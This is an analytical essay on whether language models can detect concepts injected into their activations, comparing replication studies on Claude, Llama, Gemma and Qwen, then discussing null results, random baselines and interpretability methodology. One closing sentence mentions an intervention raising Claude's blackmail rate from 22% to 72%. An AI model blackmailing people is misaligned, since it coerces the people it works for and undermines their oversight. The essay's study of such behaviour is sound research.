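Any model steered towards bread will tend to talk about bread, so asking what it is thinking about would prove little. Asking whether anything unusual is present is a better test, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself lead to a "yes".

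The appendix to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

The 20% success rate is based on 50 trials, so it is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many settings also tends to exaggerate the rate. The false-positive rate of zero is more certain, since 100 trials without a false positive make a true rate above 3% unlikely.

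Lindsey also asked 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and injections did not make Claude say yes more often. Random vectors had to be longer than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then they produced a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. In another version of the prompt, Claude could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could talk about the injected word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of trials.

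### The criteria and the scoring rubric

Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's description of its internal state is correct |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different |
| Internality | The model does not work out its state by reading its own output |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it, and does not just turn the state into words |

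The 20% figure comes from a separate grading rubric. Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether each reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and did not mention that concept before reporting the thought.

A reply can pass the rubric without meeting all four criteria. Checking the order of the words helps with internality, but no reply can show that the model had a metacognitive representation, and Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate one directly. Opus 4.1 passed the rubric on about 20% of trials, but this does not show that it met all four criteria on those trials.

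### Two verdicts on Llama 3.1 405B

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) conclude in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that they broadly replicate Lindsey's finding on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. An independent researcher reported on LessWrong that the same Llama model had no successes in 400 trials. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) in very large models.

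| | Lederman and Mahowald | The LessWrong study |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Eight, labelled 20 to 90 | 84 of 126 in the main run, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths | 3 to 11, of which the main results use 7 to 10 | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, then a finer sweep around 11 |
| Concepts | 821 | 2 ("love" and "all caps") |
| Injection trials | 26,272 | 400 in the main run |
| False positives | 0 of 50 | 0 of 80 |
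| Numerical precision | Not stated | 8-bit |
| Exclusions | Incoherent and off-topic replies, and strengths with little detection | None; an incoherent reply is a failure |
| Grader | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What counts | Detection and correct naming, reported separately | A coherent reply that claims detection and then names the concept |
| Best result | 31.7% detection, 12.9% correct naming | 0% |

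The bottom row compares different quantities. Lederman and Mahowald's 31.7% is the share of coherent replies that claim a detection, even if they name the wrong concept. Their 12.9% is closer to Lindsey's measure but also leaves out incoherent replies. If half the replies at that layer had been incoherent, 12.9% of the rest would be about 6% of all trials. The grader was also told to be very lenient, for example to accept "cold" for "snow".

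The choice of strengths also raised the figures. Lederman and Mahowald excluded strengths at which detection stayed below 25% even at the best layer, so their reported peak was unlikely to fall far below 25%. However, they averaged over four strengths, which gives a lower figure than reporting only the best one, as Lindsey did.

The LessWrong study describes its rubric as matching Lindsey's definition of introspection, but the items it scored come from his grading rubric. Its result of zero therefore means that no reply passed all of them. Under weaker injections, Llama's text stayed coherent but the concept didn't appear in it, and under stronger ones Llama named the concept but its text no longer made sense.

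The two studies had no concept in common, and a strength of 10 need not mean the same thing in both. The researcher used 8-bit weights to fit the model on rented hardware, and these may also have disturbed the activations. But the studies differed most in which part of the network they examined.

### Which layers the two studies tested

Lederman and Mahowald do not say whether their layer numbers are indices or percentages of the model's depth. They used the same range, 20 to 90, for two models of different depths, which would make sense for percentages, but elsewhere they write "layer 25" as if counting layers. For Llama's 126 layers, the two readings give:

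| Label | Result for Llama | If the label is an index | If it is a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L30 | Highest detection (31.7%) and naming (12.9%) | Layer 30 | About layer 38 |
| L70 | Lowest detection (4.3%) | Layer 70 | About layer 88 |
| L80 | Lowest naming (0.7%) | Layer 80 | About layer 101 |

The LessWrong study tested layers 70, 84, 90 and 100. On either reading, none of these is within 30 layers of the peak, and all four lie in or near the part of the network where Lederman and Mahowald found the least detection.

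The LessWrong researcher had a good reason to test layer 84 of Llama, because it is about two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth where Opus 4.1 did best. The two studies agree on the narrower point that Llama shows little or no detection at that depth. Even the 4.3% at layer 70 may not be real detection, because 50 trials without a false positive are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

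### What 0 out of 400 can rule out

If every trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 400 trials were divided into 20 cells of 20, each with one concept, one strength and one version of the prompt. If one of these cells matched Lindsey's best setting and Llama had Claude's success rate, the chance of no success in that cell would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

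| Assumed success rate | No success in 20 trials | No success in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Opus 4.1 at its best setting) | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 12.9% (Llama's naming rate at L30) | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.7% (Llama's naming rate at L80) | 87% | 75% |

The first row is strong evidence only if the cell used the right layer and strength for Llama. Trials at other settings add little, because even a model that can detect injected concepts would fail them. If Lederman and Mahowald's late-layer rates are about right, the LessWrong study would probably have recorded no successes at any one setting. Their 0.7% is a high estimate of the rate under the LessWrong rubric, because their naming score was more lenient.

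The calculation also assumes that all concepts are equally easy to detect, but in a test on Gemma 3 27B, the model detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. Running more trials on only two concepts does little to correct for this variation. For example, if a model always detected 20% of concepts and never detected the others, its average success rate would be 20%, but the chance that it detected neither of two randomly chosen concepts would be 0.8², or 64%, however many trials one ran.

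The zero is therefore "undiagnostic" about the broad question of whether Llama 405B can detect and name injected concepts. It is evidence against the narrower prediction that Llama behaves like Opus 4.1 at the same relative depth, although the small number of concepts and the 8-bit weights also weaken that evidence. The zero gives very little support to the idea that the ability requires Anthropic's post-training.

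### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald found that the models seem to notice an injection without knowing its content. Llama's most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 21.3% of its wrong answers and 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial knowledge of the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it instead.

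The timing also suggests that detecting and naming are separate. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected word much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. Steering throughout the reply keeps pushing the model towards the word, so the model may eventually say it without having identified it.

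This limits what a pass on Lindsey's rubric shows, because a model could pass by detecting only that something is wrong, with ordinary steering then leading it to name the concept. Lindsey anticipated part of this, writing that it isn't surprising for a steered model to name the concept once it has noticed the injection, and that the noticing is what needs explaining.

Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to say yes to this kind of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald steered a model while asking it whether a different model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often, or nearly so, as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it detected actual injections at a higher rate than it made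 either claim.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap in report rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered the rate of reports. Prompt length could explain most of the gap. They still think some effect remains beyond the controls, which seems reasonable for the early layers, but its size depends on the wording. I would call the broad claim that Llama 405B detects injections "qualified".

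### Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. At strength 4, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials with an injection and in none without one. At strength 2, it detected 10.8% of injected concepts and both detected and named 4.6%.

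These results make it unlikely that only Anthropic's post-training produces the ability. The project wasn't fully independent, since Lindsey advised it. The team also selected the setting that worked best, in a model that did better than others of its size. That could inflate the 39%, but it is very unlikely to have created such a large gap between trials with and without an injection.

Some kind of post-training seems necessary. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Lindsey's base models had also failed to distinguish the two cases. Among the checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to distinguish them first appeared after direct preference optimization.

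Training an assistant can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests. At a strength of 2, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate on another model could therefore partly reflect a trained reluctance to claim to have thoughts.

The team used transcoders to look for the mechanism. By default, a set of "gate" entries pushes Gemma towards "No". An injection activates many earlier entries, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. Resetting the strongest gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from an injection trial into a trial with no injection raised reports from zero to as much as 25.1%. So the gates are only part of the cause of the reports.

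The Gemma results confirm that this model can detect injected concepts. They also match Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detecting a concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. The two teams differ on how robust detection is, although both tested Qwen3-235B. Macar and colleagues found moderate detection and no false positives with three versions of the prompt, but worse results when the prompt gave hints or didn't mention injections.

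### Qwen 32B, with the steering switched off

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a concept vector while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They switched the steering off before asking the model about the vector, so any effect on the answer had to come through the cache, as in Berg and Kaiser's test of valence.

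The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of sampling replies. With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

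The document did more than bring the model closer to a tipping point, as the log-odds show:

log-odds = log [*p*(yes) / *p*(no)]

If we count every answer as yes or no, the injection raised the log-odds of a yes by about 0.4 without the document and about 4.4 with it. As the experiment is described here, filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect.

A researcher who used only the plain prompt and counted sampled answers would have reported that Qwen cannot detect injected concepts. But a prompt that works best for one model can hurt another. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

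The model also carried some information about which concept the team had injected. In a post on the same project, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write that Qwen, unlike Claude, could not name concepts freely, so the team gave it a shuffled list of nine and read its prediction from a late layer, before the final answer. With the best prompt for this task, it picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

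Random noise could not produce such a pattern. But Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of steering may persist in the cache without the model recognizing them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found that the model's yes-or-no detection was at chance under the prompts where it identified concepts best. The verdict for Qwen 32B is "qualified", because detection persists after the steering is removed but depends heavily on the prompt.

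### A shift towards yes or towards uncertainty

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, and counting yes answers can miss this. If the probability of "yes" to "Is the Earth flat?" is 0.001%, raising the log-odds by 4.4 would bring it to only about 0.08%, so the model would still almost always say no. The same shift could change many answers to a question the model is less sure about. Lindsey counted answers to his control questions, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared probabilities, so neither control fully rules out a general bias toward yes.

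*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's raw scores instead. The model had an adjusted detection accuracy of 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer. But those injections raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and also by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

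*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.999 for the same model, with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the control question, but draws the opposite conclusion. It treats the model's yes answers as genuine sensitivity to the injection because the average signal on the control question was close to zero. Hahami and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because large shifts in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, and the correlation means that the injections that moved one answer also moved the other.

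The small Llama still had some information about the injections. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. A general push towards "yes" cannot explain either result. The model could do both tasks only when the injection was in early layers. The same model therefore shows some sign of introspection when asked where a concept was injected, but not when asked whether one was.

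A study of 14 open models from five families proposed a more general explanation, that injections make models less certain. Injections moved confident "no" answers towards yes and confident "yes" answers, such as to "Is the Earth round?", towards no. On average across models, an injection shifted answers to the detection question by only 0.013 points more than answers to the factual questions (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). The models also did not reliably distinguish questions about the injected concept from questions about a different one.

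The extra shift varied widely between models. It was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 in one with 32 billion. The average also covers every layer and strength tested, which would dilute an effect that appears only in a narrow range of layers, as it did in Claude. Results also differed in Lederman and Mahowald's largest models, where injections at most layers made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on plain factual questions but much more likely on the detection question.

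A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that the 14-model study had left the steering on while the model answered. This is a good objection to using the named word as evidence, because the vector was still making that word more likely. It also applies partly to the yes-or-no scores, since the vector was present at the position where the researcher read the answer. But Lindsey's original experiment also left the steering on, so the objection weakens his naming evidence at least as much.

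Many of Macar and colleagues' gates are active in negative answers to questions in general. An injection that suppresses them might therefore be how Gemma detects an anomaly, or it might just weaken the model's usual "no". Both explanations predict more "yes" answers only when there is an injection, so the zero false positives don't distinguish between them.

### Anomalies, injections and definitions

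A model that reliably notices a disturbance may not recognize it as an intervention on its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Lindsey used only normal and steered trials, so "something is unusual" and "someone changed my activations" were true on the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on these trials, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection.

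Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent something *about* its own representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold would detect injections without having any such representation. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and does not directly translate the anomaly into words.

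This dispute is partly about the definition. Lindsey allows that a model may detect only that a thought was unusual in its context, so a model's failure to distinguish injections from odd prompts is consistent with his claim as worded. That failure is still evidence against the stronger reading that these models monitor the activations themselves.

Zou and colleagues also designed a test that a push towards "yes" cannot pass. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the first word, so they needed no language model as a judge:

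| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. The team had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a first round, so these figures overstate performance on concepts in general. The results also varied with arbitrary details such as the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

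Random vectors of the same length did not help the models find the position. This makes the size of the disturbance an unlikely explanation, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of the same length can do different amounts of damage to a model's computations. A fairer control would also match the amount of damage.

### The verdict depends on the measure

The open-model results disagree less once each is paired with the particular claim it tested.

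| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B passes Lindsey's rubric | The LessWrong study's zero, from late layers and two concepts | Undiagnostic |
| Llama 405B reports injections | Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates in early layers | Qualified by layer and prompt |
| Gemma 3 27B reports injections only when there are any | Macar and colleagues' 500 concepts | Confirmed |
| Qwen 32B detects an injection after the steering stops | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' probabilities of "yes" | Qualified by prompt |
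| Llama 8B's yes-or-no answers respond specifically to injections | Hahami and colleagues' comparison with factual questions | Contradicted |
| Small open models can locate an injection | The sentence test and Zou and colleagues' token test | Qualified by layer, concept and labels |
| Open models distinguish injections from odd prompts | Singh and colleagues' added trials | Contradicted for the four models tested |

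The label "contradicted" is safe for Llama 8B because some of the 14 models have large positive scores, which shows that the measure can detect a real difference. The label applies only to Llama 8B's yes-or-no answers, since the sentence test shows that the model has information about injections that does not appear in those answers.

### Why this does not settle the question for Claude

The positive results show that models from other developers can notice injections, which makes Lindsey's claim about Claude more plausible, but they don't show that Claude does it in the same way. The best layer for injection was about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, 60% through Gemma 3 27B, and no more than about 30% through Llama 405B. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues traced detection mainly to MLP layers and found no single attention head that mattered much. Zou and colleagues searched for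 groups of attention heads and found sets that control whether three smaller models report an injection. Because the two teams used different tasks and models, the mechanism is unsettled even in open models.

The negative results are just as inconclusive about Claude. Claude may be larger than any of these models, and its post-training is different. Lindsey found large differences even among Claude models, including between versions that share a base model. Llama 8B's general shift towards "yes" therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.1 has the same shift.

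The 20% might also have a less interesting explanation. An injection might weaken Claude's usual "no", and the continued steering would then supply the right word. Lindsey's control questions make this less likely, but he doesn't report the raw scores for "yes" and "no" or a version of the main experiment in which the steering stops before Claude answers. Only Anthropic could run both tests on Opus 4.1, along with Singh and colleagues' trials with misleading prompts.

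## Why a transfer result has several explanations

The 400 failed trials on Llama 3.1 405B could mean that Llama cannot detect injected concepts, or only that the researcher injected them at the wrong layers. Most failures in the earlier cases are similarly ambiguous, because a claim about a model's internals predicts a measurement only when combined with further assumptions.

### What a failed prediction refutes

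St Quinton and Trafimow (2025), in *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, call these auxiliary assumptions. They set out the logic of a failed prediction in three steps:

1. If the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the prediction should come true.
2. The prediction did not come true.
3. Therefore the theory is false, or at least one auxiliary assumption is.

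Newton's theory of gravitation predicts that a rock and a feather dropped in a vacuum will land together. If they don't, the theory may be wrong, or the experimenter may have released one of them early. Every experiment tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't by itself show which of them to give up. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

A transfer test usually depends on at least four auxiliary assumptions, and each has been doubtful in one of the earlier cases:

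| Assumption | Example of the doubt |
|---|---|
| The second model has the ability | Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymes, with or without steering |
| The layer matches | The null result on Llama 405B came from layers far from the best ones |
| The dictionary captures the feature | A Llama dictionary with 32,768 entries may have none for a rare landmark |
| The prompts elicit the behaviour | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely reacted to injections until its prompt explained how they could be detected |

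Researchers can check most of these assumptions separately, so the Duhem–Quine problem does not make them all equally doubtful. If the checked assumptions hold, a failed transfer is stronger evidence against the claim.

### Hidden moderators

Psychologists have had the same argument about failed replications. Defenders of the original finding can always suggest that the two studies differed in some unnoticed moderator, which is a variable, such as the participants' age, that changes the size of an effect.

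*Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015) describes the psychologist Joseph Cesario's argument that behaviour depends on a great many moderators, most of them still unknown, so failed replications will remain ambiguous until theories specify which ones matter. It contrasts this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's warning that anyone with enough imagination can save any theory by adjusting the background assumptions. If defenders can appeal to a hidden moderator after every failure, the appeal doesn't help separate true claims from false ones.

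Earp and Trafimow argue that a replication can be informative without being conclusive. One failed replication doesn't have to make a scientist abandon a theory, but enough failures should raise doubts about it if the scientist stated it precisely.

A proposed moderator is also more credible if it makes a new prediction. The season did in Otto Loewi's case, since anyone could test it by repeating his experiment with winter frogs. The layer explanation for the null result on Llama 405B predicts that the model will detect at least some injected concepts, under the same scoring rules, when the injection is much earlier in the network. The reply that Llama is just too different from Claude predicts nothing, so it deserves little weight.

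If an effect appears only at certain layers, with certain prompts and in one family of models, a claim about language models in general was too broad, even if those conditions explain the transfer result well. Its defenders can still claim the effect under those conditions, but the verdict on the general claim is at best "qualified".

### How much a null result should change the odds

Suppose that a claim starts at even odds and that the test would give a null result (no effect) 95% of the time if the claim were false. Let *t* be the chance of a null result if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, after a null result

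P(claim is true) = *t* / (*t* + 0.95)

| Chance of a null result if the claim is true | Chance that the claim is true after a null result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 50% |

At 20%, the null result is strong evidence against the claim. At 80%, it hardly matters, although the data may look exactly the same.

Suppose that the test works only if all four auxiliary assumptions hold, that they are independent, and that a true claim always produces the effect when they hold. If each assumption is 95% likely, all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, so a true claim gives a null result about 19% of the time. If each is 67% likely, all four hold only 20% of the time, so a true claim gives a null result 80% of the time. A researcher who thinks each assumption is more likely true than false may therefore not notice that a null result would barely count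 against the claim.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Five independent null results at 80% would lower the chance that the claim is true from 50% to about 30%, but five from the same inadequate dictionary would provide little more evidence than one.

A success on a weak test can still be strong evidence if a false claim would rarely produce the same effect. If a true claim produces the effect 20% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a success raises the claim's probability from 50% to 80%. But if a true claim produces the effect 80% of the time and steering with almost any vector produces it 60% of the time, a success raises the probability only from 50% to 57%. St Quinton and Trafimow note more generally that a prediction can come true because an auxiliary assumption is false. In interpretability, the assumption that most needs checking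 is often that the method would find nothing if there were nothing to find.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where an interpretability method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a neural network with random weights.

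The paper proposes running the same analysis on *B* randomized copies of the network and computing

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The researchers tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model, and on Pythia-160M, using 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe predicts | Result against a simple baseline | Result against random copies |
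|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
| Where a place is on the map (Pythia-160M) | The token embeddings alone do far better than guessing | The final layers are clearly better |

The sentiment comparison isolates the contribution of training. Much of the information about sentiment is in the words themselves, and some of it remains after passing through random layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The choice of random network matters for the same reason. In the Pythia test, the copies kept the trained embeddings, so the probe had to find more than the embeddings already contained. Three probing tasks on two small models are also too few to estimate how many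 published findings would fail such a test.

Dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. In many settings, automatically generated labels predicted the activity of dictionary entries about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, though the gap between the two was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they also replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks had passed along structure already in the text.

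Dictionary entries from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while entries from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network could therefore easily produce an entry like the Llama one that responded to "coff". An entry like the one that responded to "coffee", "espresso" and their Japanese equivalents would be more surprising. That entry's effect on the text is even better evidence that it reflects something learned in training, since a random network writes no coherent text to steer.

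Causal methods can also produce false positives. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for the part of the network that holds each of the algorithm's variables. They replace that part's activations with those from another input and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations.

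In their experiments, randomly initialized language models matched an algorithm for indirect object identification with 100% accuracy. The smallest Pythia models did too, although they cannot do the task. Checking whether the Pythia models could do the task would have exposed their match as misleading.

The theorem does not apply when the mapping has to be linear, as in most published work. The mappings needed for a perfect match also became simpler as the Pythia models trained. The theorem still matters for transfer tests, because a second team that searches with a more flexible mapping than the original team may find the same algorithm in a model that does not use it.

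### Several explanations of the same network

A trained network can also have many explanations that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

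Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four gates did not reduce it further.

These counts come from toy networks and don't prove the same of language models. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has very few cases to get right. A language task constrains an explanation more, but a language model also has vastly more components to build one from. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem could disappear at scale, but argue that someone would have to show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

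*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a simpler example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If we switch off B, the network still gives the right answer, so it seems to compute its output through A. But if we switch off A instead, the answer is still right, which supports the same claim about B. We can't choose between the two explanations by preferring the smaller circuit, because each circuit has one node.

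Suppose two teams study identical copies of this network, and one reports that the output depends only on A while the other reports that it depends only on B. This would look like a failed replication even though the networks are the same. The teams could resolve the disagreement by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, so it can't depend only on B. The same test on B shows that it can't depend only on A either, which leaves the explanation with both routes.

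Gemma 3 27B seems to have two routes for producing its rhymes, since blocking either one alone did little damage. But nobody knows in advance where such routes are in a language model, or which interventions would separate them.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers say which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. They add that even a successful intervention supports only a limited claim. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, those activations affect refusals on the prompts tested, but they may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new prompts.

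### When a synonym changes the reading

Transfer tests nearly always use somewhat different prompts from the original study. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much rewording changes what a dictionary shows. They recorded the 20 most active entries for a sentence, reworded it, and computed

overlap = entries in both top-20 lists / entries in either list

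For an SAE on GPT-2, changing one word to a synonym gave an average overlap of 0.37 across the layers, or about 11 shared entries out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or four to five shared entries. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B was much steadier, with an overlap of 0.78 after one synonym change.

Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to prove limits on how far a dictionary's output can differ from the computation it replaces. Each proof covers one layer and a region of activations built from reworded versions of a sentence. In GPT-2, the proven limits grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors in those layers, which suggests that the growth was not only due to overly cautious proofs. Training the dictionary with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90% at layer 6. Even so, they could prove for only two or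 three of the 20 most active entries that no rewording in the region would displace them.

These results do not prove that dictionaries must fail. The main ones concern GPT-2, and the researchers cannot yet combine the proofs for single layers into one for the whole model. A change in the active entries can also be correct, because a synonym from a thesaurus can alter the meaning of a sentence. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes, so its computation had changed in those cases too.

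In a transfer test, researchers should reword the prompts on one model before comparing two. If rewording alone replaces half of the active entries, a similar difference between two models is little evidence that the models themselves differ.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

Readers could judge these alternatives more easily if the original papers stated what their conclusions depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checks ten well-known papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. In activation patching, for example, one condition is that the patch does not work by activating a pathway the model normally leaves unused.

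None of the ten papers devoted a section to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Lin and Liu judged that the researchers in eight papers had at least partly relied on a performance measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, instead of stating the assumptions. The sample included "Scaling Monosemanticity" and the original paper on indirect object identification.

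The audit documents a gap but doesn't show how common it is, because Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and a single person coded them. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, which they borrowed from economics. They report that a larger check of 30 papers found no such section either, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly contain one, so that result was almost guaranteed. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly stated its assumptions.

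Lin and Liu also note that removing part of a representation may have no effect because the model stores the concept elsewhere too. This ambiguity applies to the emotion directions in the Qwen2.5 models.

### Rules for the four verdicts

Researchers already recommend some of the necessary checks. Lan and colleagues advise running a method on null baselines and using several sets of prompts. For its 2026 reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited entries that test random baselines and other models. It welcomed negative results as evidence about the limits of a claim. But a negative result shows a limit only if the test could have succeeded, so a transfer test needs five checks.

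The researcher should first test, without any intervention, whether the second model has the ability. The model's baseline performance also limits how large an effect to expect. Gemma 2 2B, for example, often failed to rhyme even without patching.

A positive control is an intervention that should work in the same set-up whether or not the claim is true. Ma and Rui had one when they patched the rhyme word as well as the newline. Its effect should be about as hard to detect as the claimed effect. For example, forcing a model to output "rabbit" at the last token shows that the code works, but not that the method could find a plan made eight tokens earlier. Where no natural control exists, researchers can train a known behaviour into the model and check that the method finds it.

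Together, these two checks could lower the chance that a true claim gives a null result from 80% to 20%. After a null result, the claim would then have a 17% chance of being true instead of 46%.

A successful transfer needs to be compared with a random baseline. For steering, the baseline is random vectors that disturb the model about as much as the real vector does. For probes and dictionaries, it is a network with randomized weights. Twenty random copies are enough for a *p* below 0.05 under the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, since 1/21 is 0.048. Some baselines, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, don't require retraining the model.

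The smallest detectable effect is the smallest difference that the test would usually notice. For two rates measured on *n* runs each, a conventional test at the 5% level will detect a difference 80% of the time if it is at least about

2 / √*n*

With 50 runs per condition, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 28 percentage points, and with 400 runs it is about 10. These figures assume rates near 50%, and the test is somewhat more sensitive when both rates are close to 0% or both are close to 100%. Fifty runs would be plenty to detect an increase in blackmail from 22% to 72%, as in Claude, but would probably miss an increase of 15 points in a smaller model. The researcher therefore has to decide how small an effect would still support the claim.

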